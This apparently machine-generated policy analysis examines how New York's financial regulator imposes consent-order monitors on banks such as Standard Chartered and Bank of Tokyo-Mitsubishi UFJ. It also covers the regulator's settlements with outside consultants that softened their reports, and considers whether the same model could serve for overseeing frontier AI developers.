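# New York Department of Financial Services consent-order monitors as a template for frontier AI oversight

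## How the Department of Financial Services licenses, examines and settles with companies

The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), created in 2011, regulates banks, insurers and virtual currency companies in New York. On its fifteenth anniversary in October 2026, DFS reported $575 million in penalties over the previous five years and more than $765 million returned to residents, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York financial regulator marks 15 years, cites consumer recoveries* (2026). DFS often settles cases through consent orders, in which a company accepts penalties and duties and gives up a contested hearing. In a few of these orders, the company also takes on an independent monitor, an outside person or firm that the company pays and DFS approves or chooses. The monitor reviews the company's compliance and reports to DFS.

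From January 1, 2027, DFS will also house an office that oversees frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. New York's RAISE Act creates that office but gives it no express power to examine a developer or to impose a monitor. DFS has installed monitors in companies that needed its permission to do business, which AI developers don't need. How much does the DFS method depend on the power to license, and could a regulator without it still put a monitor inside an AI company? No single provision of the Banking Law creates the monitor. DFS's power to install one comes from a sequence of steps: a license, an examination, adverse findings, the threat of a penalty or of losing the license, and then a settlement.

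### License and examination

A license here means any charter, license or registration that a company needs in order to do business and that the regulator can refuse or revoke. A fairly recent example is the BitLicense, which DFS requires under its rule *Virtual Currencies* (Part 200 of title 23 of the state's regulations). Nobody may transmit, exchange, issue or hold virtual currency for others without one if the activity involves New York or a New York resident, so a California company needs a BitLicense to serve New Yorkers. The applicant submits fingerprints, financial statements, its written compliance policies and background reports on its officers and main stockholders. The superintendent, who heads DFS, investigates the applicant's "character and general fitness" and can refuse the license or attach conditions to it. A licensed company needs written approval before it launches a materially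 new product, merges or changes hands. The rule covers financial activity, so writing and distributing software does not by itself require a license.

An examination is DFS's inspection of a licensed company's books, systems and staff, and DFS can begin one without suspecting a violation. This power comes mainly from section 36 of the Banking Law (*Examinations; right of inspection; penalties for refusing to permit examination*, on the New York State Senate's site). The superintendent can examine a bank whenever he or she judges it "necessary or advisable", and must do so at least once a year, or every eighteen months for small banks in good condition. Examiners look at the bank's finances, "the policies of its management" and whether it obeys the law. DFS can examine foreign banks' New York branches at any time and for any purpose. It typically conducts the yearly branch examinations with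 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, according to the legal blog Money Laundering News. A company that refuses an examination forfeits money to the state for each day it refuses.

BitLicense holders face similar rules. DFS must examine them at least once every two calendar years, and they must give it immediate access to all their facilities and records, wherever located, including those of affiliates. They must also report their own violations as soon as they discover them.

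The statute gives DFS much less power over companies outside the licensed group. Before the superintendent can examine a company that merely does business with a bank, a state judge must find the examination necessary or expedient for learning whether the bank's capital is impaired or its depositors are at risk. Section 36 lets the superintendent investigate any person or company, licensed or not, and inspect the relevant records. But that power covers only violations of the Banking Law itself, so it does not give DFS a general right to inspect unlicensed companies.

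DFS generally charges its supervision costs to the businesses it regulates, and in April 2023 it adopted a rule that extended this arrangement to virtual currency licensees, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2023) explained. Licensing therefore also gives DFS a way to pay its examiners, and an AI office that wanted examiners would need a source of funding too.

Under section 36, examination and investigation reports and the correspondence arising from them, including the company's own copies, are confidential and exempt from subpoena. The superintendent may publish them if "the ends of justice and the public advantage" call for it. Lawyers call this material confidential supervisory information. The regulator owns it, and a bank may not share it even with another government agency without written approval, according to Jenner & Block's *Fintech Focus*. The New York branch of the Chinese bank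 ICBC gave examination material to an overseas affiliate, which disclosed it to a foreign regulator while the branch's request for permission was still pending. In January 2024 DFS fined the bank $30 million in a consent order that also dealt with money-laundering controls, and the Federal Reserve fined it another $2.4 million, according to Orrick's *NYDFS and Fed order bank to pay fines for BSA/AML non-compliance* (2024).

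The secrecy lets a company be candid with examiners without giving information to its competitors or plaintiffs' lawyers. It also means the public sees little of what examiners find unless DFS publishes it, usually in a consent order. The statute's wording seems broad enough to keep most of what a monitor writes confidential as well.

### From findings to a consent order

DFS's *In the Matter of Block, Inc* (2025) describes how the payments company Block, which runs Cash App, was licensed, examined and brought to a settlement. DFS licensed Block as a money transmitter in 2013 and gave it a BitLicense in 2018. Two full-scope examinations, covering periods up to September 2022, led to an enforcement investigation. DFS found that Block's compliance staff had fallen far behind the company's growth. The backlog of alerts about possibly suspicious transactions grew from about 18,000 in 2018 to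 more than 169,000 in 2020. Between February 2021 and September 2022, Block took an average of 129 days after an alert to file a suspicious activity report. Its systems automatically blocked Bitcoin transfers to a wallet only when more than 10% of the wallet's exposure was to wallets connected with terrorism. In April 2025 Block agreed to pay $40 million and hire a monitor.

Examinations usually start this process, but one bad result does not necessarily lead to a penalty. Money Laundering News concluded from a 2022 case that repeated violations over several examinations are what reliably bring enforcement. A company's own report can also start the process. Order Express, a small DFS licensee, reported a security incident to DFS, which opened an investigation that ended in a consent order and a $250,000 fine, according to Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for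 inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026).

Once DFS has findings, it can issue orders under section 39 of the Banking Law, *Orders of superintendent* (2025) on the Senate's site. The superintendent can order a company to appear and explain an apparent violation, stop unauthorized or unsafe practices, restore its capital, restore its reserves, or keep its books in a prescribed way. None of these five provisions mentions a monitor. The section covers the kinds of company it lists, and the legislature extends it by adding to the list. A 2025 law will add licensed buy-now-pay-later lenders once DFS has written the rules for them. Virtual currency companies are not on the list, but Block was covered because it also held a money transmitter license.

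Penalties come from section 44, *Violations; penalties*, which sets a daily maximum for each violation and requires notice and a hearing first.

| Type of company | Any violation | Violation or reckless unsafe practice that forms a pattern, causes more than minimal loss or brings a gain | Knowing misconduct with losses that threaten the company's soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money transmitters, mortgage servicers and similar licensees | $2,500 a day | $15,000 a day | $75,000 a day |
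| Banks and licensed foreign banks | $5,000 a day | $25,000 a day | $250,000 a day or 1% of assets, whichever is less |

These sums accrue daily for each violation, so they can add up even though each is modest for companies of this size. DFS cited the provision with the $15,000 ceiling when it penalized Block. At that rate, the $40 million penalty corresponds to about 2,667 days of one violation, or a little over seven years, so the total depends heavily on how many violations DFS counts and how long each one lasted. The superintendent must also weigh a company's cooperation and may reduce or waive a penalty, both of which give companies reasons to settle.

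Losing a license is a bigger threat to a company than a fine. DFS can revoke a BitLicense, after a hearing on at least ten days' notice, for any violation of the virtual currency rule or for "good cause", which includes wrongful practices that may harm the public. Section 40 of the Banking Law lets DFS revoke a foreign bank's license for any violation of law, unsafe conduct of business or disobedience to a DFS order, according to JD Supra's *Object Lesson on How Not to Respond to Consent and Enforcement Actions*. If DFS finds grounds for revocation and a need to protect depositors or the public, it can also suspend or limit a foreign bank's activities for up to 90 days without a hearing, according to FindLaw's *Revocation of authorization certificate or license or suspension of activities*. A bank that clears dollars through New York can absorb a fine more easily than the loss of its branch,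 even for three months. This probably does more than the penalty table to explain why banks sign consent orders.

Section 301(5) of New York's State Administrative Procedure Act, in the Senate's *Hearings* (2014), lets an agency close a contested proceeding by "stipulation, agreed settlement, consent order, default, or other informal method", unless another statute forbids it. The rule applies to New York agencies generally, not only to those that regulate banks or issue licenses, and it lets the parties decide the terms. A monitor therefore depends on the company's consent, which the company gives because of what DFS could otherwise do to it. An agency with weaker threats could use the same kind of settlement but would have less bargaining power.

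A consent order also creates new obligations that DFS can enforce. Section 44 penalizes a breach of "any written agreement entered into with the superintendent" in the same way as a breach of the law. Paxos, a chartered trust company that issued a digital currency for the exchange Binance, signed such an agreement in 2020 and promised to check on Binance's controls. DFS later found that it had not done so properly, and DFS's *In the Matter of Paxos Trust Company, LLC* (August 2025) treats the broken agreement as a separate violation. In Block's case, if DFS believes the company has materially breached the order, Block has ten days from receiving notice to appear and show otherwise. If Block fails to do so, that counts as presumptive evidence of breach, and DFS can then use every remedy it had before.

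Until September 2025 these orders had no formal end. Under a policy described in Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Issues Policy Statement* (2025), a company can now ask DFS for an official notice that it has met all its obligations.

### Examiners, monitors and consultants

DFS can have examiners, an independent consultant and a monitor review a company's records, sometimes at the same time. Examiners work for DFS, while an independent consultant is an outside firm hired for a defined review or repair task, usually with less authority than a monitor.

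| | Examiner | Independent monitor | Independent consultant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | DFS | DFS selects or approves; the company engages | Usually the company, with DFS's approval; sometimes DFS |
| Who pays | DFS, which charges the industry | The company | The company |
| Who receives the report | The superintendent | DFS | DFS, where the order requires it; often the company as well |
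| What each can demand | Whatever the statute or rule allows, with a daily forfeit for refusal under the Banking Law | Whatever the consent order allows | What the defined task requires |

Block's order illustrates a monitor's terms. DFS selects the monitor for twelve months and can extend the term at its sole discretion. The monitor reviews Block's money-laundering and sanctions controls, writes a report with recommendations and oversees the repairs. It can access any of Block's transactions and historical data from January 2021 onward that it deems necessary. DFS can revise the work plan after consulting Block and the monitor. An examiner could have asked for most of the same records, but the monitor adds time and labor because it can stay with one company for a year or more at that company's expense.

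The line between monitor and consultant is less firm than the table suggests, and the title matters less than who chose the firm and who reads its drafts. In its 2022 settlement with Robinhood Crypto, DFS let a consultant that the company had already hired become the "Independent Consultant" under the order, reporting to DFS. *NYDFS Monitorships*, an article by Matthew Levine, who once ran enforcement at DFS, observes that the consultant was arguably reviewing its own work. DFS did keep the right to replace it after six months. A consultant's findings can also lead to large penalties. At the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, a consultant appointed by DFS uncovered failures in transaction monitoring, and in December 2016 the bank paid $235 million and had to keep the consultant for longer, according to Money Laundering News' *2016 Year in Review* (2017).

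A DFS monitor also differs from the better-known kind that comes with a deferred prosecution agreement. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file a criminal charge in court and agree to drop it after some years if the company keeps its promises, which may include accepting a monitor. In the federal system, the charge stays on the court's docket in the meantime and a judge has to approve the pause in the speedy-trial clock, although appeals courts have left judges little room to question the terms. A DFS settlement involves no judge. Block could have contested its penalty at a hearing and then asked a state court to review the result, but by settling it agreed that no court or other agency could review any part of the order. DFS picks the monitor, sets its scope, extends its term and decides whether the company has complied. This makes the arrangement quick and flexible, but a company that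 thinks its monitor has overreached can complain only to DFS.

### How often DFS has used monitors

DFS imposed its first widely noticed monitor in 2012, on the British bank Standard Chartered. Lawyers saw a change of attitude, which Debevoise's *The Rise in Foreign Bank Enforcement Actions in New York* (2013) attributed to DFS's enhanced enforcement authority and the enforcement backgrounds of many of its senior staff. According to Levine, DFS imposed more than a dozen monitorships on large companies between 2012 and 2018. Most had ended by 2019 or 2020, but Deutsche Bank's, which DFS extended twice, was an exception.

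Levine then saw signs that monitors were returning from 2022, but called the trend tentative. Of the three settlements behind it, only the one with the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase involved a traditional monitor. Robinhood Crypto had its converted consultant. National Bank of Pakistan paid $35 million after six examination cycles of poor results at its New York branch, but DFS gave it another year to fix the problems, keeping a consultant and a monitor in reserve.

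Block's order of April 2025 added another monitor. Four months later Paxos settled without one. It paid $26.5 million, committed another $22 million to compliance and promised progress reports every six months for three years. DFS gave substantial weight to its cooperation, and Paxos had already hired an outside consultant. The reported settlements of 2026 are much smaller. Besides Order Express, they include $2.25 million from two Delta Dental companies over cybersecurity (Willkie, *NYDFS reaches $2.25 million cybersecurity settlement with Delta Dental*, 2026) and just over $675,000 in fines and refunds from Santander's vehicle finance arm (Law360, *NY Says Santander Unit Will Pay $675K Over Extension Fees*). Adding Coinbase and Block to Levine's figure brings the total number of monitors since 2012 to at least fifteen. This count comes from individual orders and may miss some.

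In written testimony to legislators in February 2025, the superintendent said DFS had closed 117 enforcement actions since August 2021, with more than $418 million in penalties. Five or fewer monitorships are known from those years, so monitors are rare even if the true number is somewhat higher.

Levine offers a practical reason for DFS to impose monitors sparingly. The company bears the fees and the disruption, but monitorships "are no cakewalk for DFS either". Enforcement and supervisory staff have to spend a lot of time managing a monitor, so the agency has little incentive to impose one unless it believes the case needs it. Levine managed such cases at DFS and now works at a private law firm, which may color this view, but the point is hard to dispute because somebody at the agency has to read the reports, settle arguments about scope and know enough about the business to tell a good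 report from a lenient one.

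## Standard Chartered: the first monitor and what it found, 2012 to 2019

Standard Chartered is a British bank whose New York branch mainly clears dollars, meaning it completes dollar payments between banks and customers abroad. The branch has held a New York license since 1976. DFS opened its case against the bank on August 6, 2012, with its *Order Pursuant to Banking Law § 39* (2012). According to the order, the branch was by then clearing about $190 billion a day.

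DFS accused the bank of hiding about 60,000 payments for Iranian clients, worth at least $250 billion, from its regulators. US sanctions barred most dealings with Iran but, until November 2008, allowed "U-turn" payments, which began and ended at non-Iranian banks abroad and only passed through the United States. The American clearing bank had to check that each payment qualified, which could cause delays. Staff in London and Dubai avoided these checks by removing Iranian names from payment messages before they reached New York. London staff had a manual with instructions to type a full stop into the field that would otherwise have identified the Iranian bank. As the business grew, the bank automated the editing, with a separate queue for each Iranian client.

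In its reply that August, Standard Chartered said that well over 99.9% of the payments had complied with the U-turn rules, and that the rest came to less than $14 million. DFS had counted the payments that the bank disguised, while the bank counted those that sanctions law prohibited. DFS later accepted that some of the disguised payments might have been lawful. But six of the seven violations in its 2012 order concerned false records, unreported misconduct or obstruction of examiners, and only the seventh concerned the sanctions themselves. DFS could therefore build most of its case on state law, and some of the duties it relied on applied only because the bank had a licensed branch.

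### The license threat

DFS left any fine for a later hearing. It gave the bank nine days to explain why it should keep its license, and why DFS shouldn't suspend its dollar clearing until a formal revocation hearing. Insurance Journal's *UK Bank May Have Hidden $250 Billion in Iran Deals* (2012) said losing the license would be a "devastating blow" for a foreign bank.

DFS also ordered the bank to immediately accept an on-site monitor, chosen by DFS and paid for by the bank. DFS cited its powers to examine companies and issue orders, so it was claiming that it could impose a monitor without the bank's consent. Nobody tested this claim, because the bank settled eight days later.

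*Statement from Benjamin M. Lawsky, Superintendent of Financial Services* (2012) announced the terms on August 14, the day before the bank was due to appear. The bank would pay $340 million and install a monitor who would report directly to DFS for at least two years. DFS would also place its own examiners at the bank. The bank had to keep permanent staff in New York to audit any money-laundering checks it carried out abroad. The bank admitted in the September 21 consent order that it had deliberately stripped information from payment messages.

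The threat to Standard Chartered's license was probably stronger than the threat of publicity, but the bank faced both during the same eight days and their effects are hard to separate. Business Standard's *Benjamin Lawsky played hardball with Standard Chartered Plc*, a Reuters account based on a dozen interviews, describes shareholders pressing the bank to settle rather than risk its license. A columnist in Business Standard put the bank's initial offer to DFS at $5 million, which would make the final penalty 68 times as large. The Reuters account also describes executives who feared that Lawsky would release more embarrassing emails. An agency without a license to revoke could still use publicity in this way if it could obtain such emails.

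### Acting before the federal agencies

DFS worked with the Treasury, the Justice Department, the Federal Reserve and the Manhattan District Attorney until April 2012, according to International Business Times' *Who Is Benjamin Lawsky*. It then told them it planned to take a more aggressive approach. Lawsky thought the federal investigation, which began in 2010, was growing stale, although federal investigators were hoping to settle by early September. He gave the other agencies little notice of the August order and turned down a last-minute request to join a joint settlement, Business Standard reported.

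Acting alone improved DFS's bargaining position. DFS controlled the bank's state license, and in a joint settlement it would probably have had to agree with the other agencies on whether and when to threaten that license. The short deadline also stopped the bank from waiting for a general deal in which DFS would have been one claimant among several. DFS collected $340 million. The federal agencies and the Manhattan District Attorney settled four months later for a combined $327 million, according to *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee. That sum included a $100 million penalty from the Federal Reserve (2012).

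This approach had drawbacks. A bank lawyer at Jones Day complained in WGBH's *Settlement Spotlights Upstart N.Y. Regulator* (2012) that DFS had "acted prematurely" and that the regulators should have reached a conclusion together. Internal Treasury emails in *Too Big to Jail* show federal officials rushing their next big case, against HSBC, partly to avoid being "beaten to the punch again" by DFS. The Treasury's sanctions office signed off on that settlement even though one of its lawyers thought there was probably more information to find. A source close to the federal investigation of Standard Chartered predicted that other agencies would stop sharing tips with DFS. The rift doesn't seem to have lasted, since DFS and the federal agencies announced settlements with Standard Chartered together in 2019.

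### How the monitor tested the bank's system

Standard Chartered had already signed an agreement with New York's banking regulator and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2004 to repair its money-laundering controls and hire an independent consultant. Two years later, regulators asked for twelve months of data on its Iranian U-turn payments. DFS alleged in its 2012 order that the bank found 2,626 payments worth more than $16 billion but gave the regulators only four days of data. The regulators lifted the agreement in 2007, after receiving this data and a report that the consultant, Deloitte, had softened at the bank's request. Both the bank and Deloitte had reasons to leave things out.

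The monitor that DFS installed after the 2012 settlement had 24 months to evaluate the New York branch's anti-money-laundering program, including its transaction monitoring system. Standard Chartered's *New York State Department of Financial Services' Consent Order* (2014) explains that this system is separate from sanctions screening. It checks payments after they have gone through and alerts staff to unusual patterns to investigate. It uses "detection scenarios", which are rules that each describe a suspicious pattern. A scenario could flag a small trading company that suddenly starts receiving large payments from a country where it has never done business. The branch set out its scenarios in a rulebook.

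According to the August 2014 consent order (DFS, 2014), the monitor gathered historical data and tried to test the scenarios by following the procedures in the rulebook. It found that the rulebook didn't match most of the scenarios the system was using, and that the scenarios contained errors or were incomplete. As a result, the system had missed a significant number of potentially high-risk transactions, many of them from the bank's Hong Kong subsidiary and its branches in the United Arab Emirates. The bank had not noticed because its audits of the system were inadequate, and so were its tests before and after introducing it.

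DFS then filtered the transactions itself and compared the results with the bank's, according to BuzzFeed News' *New York's Financial Regulator Wants To Kill Passwords*. In a 2015 speech at Columbia Law School, Lawsky said that a check of this kind had turned up millions of suspicious transactions that a major bank had failed to flag. He didn't name the bank, but Finextra, in *New York state watchdog sets sights on bank money laundering systems*, understood it to be Standard Chartered. The consent order contains no such figure. A missed alert means that nobody reviewed a payment that needed review, which doesn't prove that a crime took place.

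A monitor who only read the rulebook might well have approved it. The system did not match the rulebook, and the monitor discovered this when trying to reproduce the system's results from real transactions. The bank could not have reported the fault because it didn't know about it, so a duty to report its own violations, though useful against many other failures, would not have exposed the problem. A comparable test at an AI developer would run stored or specially written requests through a deployed misuse filter and compare what it blocks with what the company promises in its published policy.

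Such a test requires more than a document review does. The monitor needs past data, access to the rules the system is actually running, and people who can work with both. Finding out how a control works in practice doesn't strictly require a monitor. DFS's own examination in 2011 had found that the branch's sanctions filter could not recognize misspelled names from the sanctions list. Lawsky evidently thought the method was worth using more widely. He suspected similar problems throughout the industry, and DFS planned random audits of other banks' monitoring and filtering systems.

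### What followed from the test

The bank paid another $300 million in August 2014, this time for failing to make the repairs it had promised in 2012. It also accepted restrictions on its business, which the 2014 consent order sets out in detail:

- The New York branch would stop clearing dollars for high-risk retail business clients of the Hong Kong subsidiary within 45 days.
- The bank would make good-faith efforts to drop its small and medium-sized business clients in the United Arab Emirates, apart from those it requalified in consultation with the monitor. If it had not finished within 90 days, it would stop clearing dollars for them, unless DFS gave it more time.
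- The branch needed DFS's approval to open a dollar deposit account for any new customer.
- For payments of $3,000 or more, the bank had to collect or request more information about who was sending and receiving the money.

The order barred the bank from getting around the suspension by moving clients to another affiliate or business line. DFS extended the monitor's engagement by two years, and a senior executive had to report to the chief executive every month on the repairs.

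Most of these restrictions would last until the detection scenarios were working "to a standard approved by the SCB Monitor". Under the 2012 settlement, the monitor had evaluated the bank's controls and recommended repairs. Now its approval also determined when the bank could resume part of its business. The monitor and the bank also agreed on how to identify high-risk clients, and the monitor reviewed the risks of the Hong Kong clients each month.

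The restrictions gave the bank a commercial reason to fix the system, which a penalty no longer does once the company has paid it. DFS could ask for them because it had the power to suspend the branch's clearing entirely.

### Extensions and the 2019 order

DFS extended the monitor's term again in April 2017, until the end of 2018, even though it acknowledged that the bank had made significant improvements, according to Orrick's *Upon Review, NYDFS Requires International Bank to Continue Independent Monitoring* (2017). By then the bank also had a second monitor. Standard Chartered's *Extension of the U.S. Deferred Prosecution Agreements* (2018) records that federal and Manhattan prosecutors required this monitor when they extended their own agreements with the bank in December 2014, and that it started work in July 2015. The bank therefore paid for two monitors, who reported to different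 authorities, for more than three years.

In November 2018 DFS agreed to let its monitorship expire, but replaced it with an independent consultant. DFS selected the consultant for up to a year, with the option of a second, to guide the bank through the tasks remaining from the 2012 and 2014 orders, according to Orrick's *NYDFS and international bank enter into second supplemental consent order* (2018). Standard Chartered's *Expiration of DFS Monitorship* (2018) presented the change as recognition that the bank no longer needed a monitor.

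| Date of order | Penalty to DFS | Outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | $340 million | Monitor for 24 months |
| August 2014 | $300 million | Monitor for two more years |
| April 2017 | None announced | Monitor until December 31, 2018 |
| November 2018 | None announced | Consultant from January 1, 2019, for up to one year, extendable by another |
| April 2019 | $180 million | Same consultant, followed by progress reports from the bank |

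The last order in the table, DFS's *Consent Order Under New York Banking Law §§ 39 and 44*, brought the bank's total penalties to DFS to $820 million. It dealt with a different set of payments. Between November 2008 and July 2014, the bank processed nearly 15,000 illegal payments for Iranian parties, worth more than $600 million. Most went through the New York branch, and this time the U-turn exemption covered none of them.

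Customers made these payments by sending instructions from Iran, through the bank's online platforms or by fax to its Dubai branch, and nobody had to edit messages for the payments to go through. The faxes often showed Iran's country code, +98, in the header. Staff had proposed checking for the code as early as 2010, but business staff in the Emirates complained about the burden and a senior sanctions officer dropped the check. The bank blocked faxes from Iran in May 2014, and the work took less than a week. It had also known since March 2012 that dozens of clients were using its online platform from Iran, but it took more than two years to shut off that access completely.

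Illegal payments therefore continued for nearly two years under a consent order that provided for a monitor. In the 2019 order, DFS credited the monitor with finding the faulty detection scenarios but attributed the discovery of these payments to its own investigation, begun in 2013. It is unclear why the monitor didn't find them, but the most likely explanation is that its remit covered the New York branch, while the weak controls were in Dubai and at head office. Even a thorough test of New York's monitoring rules wouldn't necessarily reveal that a payment had started with a fax from Tehran, especially if the file in Dubai described the customer as a local company.

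The 2019 order kept the consultant on under the 2018 terms, with access to all relevant staff, files and records, and did not bring back the monitor. Within 90 days of the consultant's departure, the bank had to submit two plans for DFS's approval, one for complying with sanctions and one for management's oversight of that compliance. It then had to send DFS progress reports every six months for two years. DFS also barred the bank from rehiring three senior officials involved in the failures.

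### Why it took seven years

The consultant's term ended on December 31, 2019, more than seven years after the first consent order. The 2014 restrictions were also no longer in effect as of that date, according to Standard Chartered (2020). DFS had first set the arrangement at 24 months, but it grew to six years of monitoring and one of consulting, either because the bank's problems were very deep or because the monitorship was slow to fix them.

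There is good evidence that the problems were deep. They involved the New York monitoring system, customer files in Dubai, online banking and senior compliance staff in two countries. Standard Chartered (2019) reported that it had increased its financial crime compliance staff sixfold since 2012. The bank had assured DFS in 2011 and again in 2012 that its sanctions controls were much improved, although illegal payments were still going through. DFS therefore had reason to keep checking for longer than it would have at a bank whose assurances had proved true.

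But depth explains the early years better than the later ones. DFS dated the bank's significant repairs from about 2014, and the violations in the 2019 settlements all happened in that year or earlier. Yet the business restrictions, which DFS had tied to the repair of one system, stayed in place for more than five years. They lasted a year longer than the monitor, whose approval was supposed to end them. Perhaps the monitor left without approving the system, or perhaps DFS changed the condition when it brought in the consultant.

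The terms of the monitorship may have contributed to this. The 2014 order set no deadline for the monitor to decide whether the scenarios were good enough, and the bank paid the monitor for as long as the work continued. DFS would have faced more criticism for releasing the bank too early than for keeping it too long. There is no evidence that the monitor deliberately prolonged its work, but only the bank had much reason to hurry. A written test standard and a deadline for the decision would have reduced this problem without weakening the test.

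It is also hard to tell how much of the bank's improvement the DFS monitor caused, because the bank changed much of its senior management, prosecutors had their own monitor there from 2015, and federal agencies were still investigating. It is easier to credit the monitor with finding the faulty detection scenarios, because the bank had missed the fault and DFS learned of it from the monitor's report.

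## Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ: softened consultant reports and a change of regulator

Managers at the Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ, Japan's largest bank, knew about a problem and persuaded an outside reviewer to play it down, whereas Standard Chartered had missed the fault its monitor found. The Japanese bank had held a New York license since 1952 and used it to clear dollars. It signed consent orders with DFS in 2013 and 2014, then gave up the license in November 2017 while a second reviewer was still at work. DFS's *Defendant Superintendent Maria Vullo's Answer, Defenses, and Counterclaims* (2018), filed in the lawsuit that followed, gives the fullest account. The bank admitted the conduct covered by the two orders, but no court ruled on DFS's accusations about the years after 2014.

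### What PwC removed from its report

Between 2002 and 2007 the bank cleared about 28,000 payments through New York, worth roughly $100 billion, for Iranian and other sanctioned parties. Staff in Tokyo were under written instructions to leave out the name of the receiving bank if it was in an "enemy country". A filter in Tokyo also stopped messages containing words that would have set off a sanctions alert in New York, so that staff could remove the words and send the messages on.

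In 2007 the bank hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to search a year of its payments and report to regulators. The bank's statement, *BTMU Reaches Settlement with New York State Department of Financial Services* (2013), stresses that it found the problem itself, stopped the practice and reported it to all its regulators. But in May 2008, when regulators asked whether the bank removed such details from payment messages, a very senior official "emphatically" denied it. Three weeks later the bank gave PwC the written instructions.

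PwC's staff understood that a search for Iranian names could not find payments if somebody had already deleted those names from them. They wrote in a draft that, had they known of the instructions at the start, "we would have used a different approach in completing this project". The bank's compliance and legal managers objected at a meeting in June 2008. PwC replaced the sentence with an assurance that the instructions "would not have impacted the completeness of the data", which was close to the opposite of what it had first written.

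The bank asked for other changes too, and PwC made them. According to DFS, it deleted:

- the English translation of the instructions, because the bank's compliance manager thought the wording "might cause unnecessary concern to the regulators";
- a recommendation that the bank's auditors look for similar instructions and for deliberate omissions from payment messages;
- a warning that PwC had not managed to review some of the payment messages;
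- a section explaining that characters such as "#" had hidden some payments involving Sudan and Myanmar from PwC's search.

PwC had also recommended a forensic investigation of the bank's payment processes. The bank refused and had its internal auditors do a narrower review, and DFS never learned of the recommendation.

These deletions affected the first settlement because DFS relied on the report when it agreed to a $250 million penalty in June 2013. By the time DFS investigated, many of the payment messages from 2002 to 2007 were no longer available, so the bank suggested estimating the total from PwC's one-year sample. Any undercount in the sample would have carried over into the estimate for the other years, and DFS didn't know then that PwC had doubted its own method.

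DFS obtained evidence of the changes shortly after that settlement. It read the correspondence between PwC and the bank and took sworn testimony from eight current and former PwC staff. PwC settled in August 2014 for $25 million. In November the bank admitted misleading DFS and paid another $315 million, more than it had paid in the earlier settlement. Retail Banker International (2014) reported that the compliance manager resigned and two other employees were banned from working with any New York bank. The bank then failed to be open with its British regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, about the New York case. The regulator fined the bank and a sister company a combined £26.8 million for this (*PRA imposes fines on The Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ Limited*, 2017).

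According to Investment Executive, PwC replied that the matter concerned a single engagement more than six years earlier, and that its detailed report had disclosed the relevant facts it learned after its search. This is partly fair, because the final report did mention that written instructions existed, and a suspicious reader could have asked to see them. But the report left out the wording of the instructions and PwC's doubts about its search, the two details most likely to make a regulator ask questions.

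### Penalizing firms that hold no license

DFS reached similar settlements with two consultants that had worked for Standard Chartered, Deloitte's financial advisory unit and Promontory Financial Group.

| Consultant and year of settlement | Work | DFS's main criticism | Payment | Bar on new work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, 2013 | Review of Standard Chartered's money-laundering controls, 2004–2005 | Removed a recommendation mainly because the bank objected; gave the bank confidential reports on other clients | $10 million | One year |
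| PwC, 2014 | Review of Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ's past payments, 2007–2008 | Removed warnings at the bank's request | $25 million | 24 months |
| Promontory, 2015 | Review of Standard Chartered's past payments, 2009–2011 | Lack of independent judgment | $15 million | Six months |

The recommendation Deloitte removed was about how banks could manipulate payment messages to evade money-laundering controls on dollar clearing, according to *Consulting Work at New York Financial Institutions* (2013), which reproduces part of DFS's announcement. Standard Chartered was manipulating messages in this way at the time. DFS found no evidence that Deloitte had helped the bank launder money, the Associated Press noted in *NY regulators fault Deloitte's bank consulting* (2013).

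None of these consultants needed a DFS license to do business, and Today's General Counsel's *PwC Gets Fine, Suspension, For Conflict In Bank Consulting Work* (2014) observed that DFS had not accused PwC of breaking a law. But DFS could still keep them out of some bank work. Business Insurance's *PwC settles with New York regulator* reported that PwC agreed not to take new engagements that required DFS either to approve it as an independent consultant or to let it see confidential supervisory information. That information includes examiners' criticisms of a bank, and a consultant who can't read them can hardly help the bank answer them.

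Promontory's case shows how strong this hold was. On August 3, 2015, DFS published a critical report on the firm and indefinitely barred it from seeing confidential supervisory information on behalf of future clients, according to Adams's *In Lieu of Legal Battle, Promontory Settles with NY*. Zagaris (2016) recounts that Promontory accused DFS of "regulatory overreach", and American Banker reported that the firm vowed to go to court. Promontory settled fifteen days after the report. The settlement shortened the bar to six months, and Promontory agreed to attest that any report it submitted to DFS for a client was objective and reflected its best independent judgment, according to Orrick's *Financial Consulting Firm Agrees to Pay $15 Million to Resolve NYDFS Investigation* (2015). Promontory then said it was glad to have settled and remained committed to integrity in its work.

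The penalties were still modest for firms of this size. Deloitte paid roughly twice its fees from Standard Chartered, and its ban affected only a handful of possible engagements, according to a person quoted in a news report that Comsure republished. The advisory unit brought in about 5% of Deloitte's $13 billion annual revenue, or about $650 million, so the payment was about 1.5% of the unit's annual revenue. Gandel (2014) noted in *PwC fined for protecting bank that it monitored* that PwC would still do plenty of compliance work for banks.

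An AI regulator could use the same method on the firms that check developers, even if it didn't license the developers. It would need to control something those firms want, such as approval to do the checking or access to confidential reports. That would help keep those firms honest, but it wouldn't oblige a developer to hire one.

### The code of conduct for consultants

Deloitte also accepted a code of conduct for its future work under DFS's supervision. It had earlier denied the accusations, and its chief executive called them a distortion of the facts in 2012. On settling, the firm said it was pleased that DFS had found no evidence that it knew of or concealed any violation by the bank, and that the new procedures were ultimately meant to become the standard for all independent consultants under DFS, according to Financial Planning's *New York Temporarily Bans Deloitte from Financial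 Consulting*. DFS modeled PwC's reforms on them the following year. The main items were:

- **Conflicts.** The bank and the consultant tell DFS about earlier work for the bank that might affect the consultant's independence. Their contract has to state that the final conclusions are the consultant's own, even where the bank disagrees.
- **Work plan.** They send DFS a plan with the procedures the consultant will follow and a timetable.
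- **Record of changes.** The final report names the people, including the bank's outside lawyers, who reviewed or commented on its findings in substance. The consultant also keeps a record of any advice to file a suspicious activity report that the bank rejected.
- **Contact with DFS.** The bank agrees in advance that the consultant can talk to DFS without the bank in the room. If the two cannot settle a material disagreement about the work, they take it to DFS.

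The last item, a private line to DFS, would probably have made the most difference at PwC. Its staff had recognized the problem and written it down, and they backed down only when the client objected. A private line would have let them tell DFS about the forensic investigation that the bank had refused. The list of commenters is weaker because it omits the deleted text, but DFS could use it to decide whom to question and whose drafts to request.

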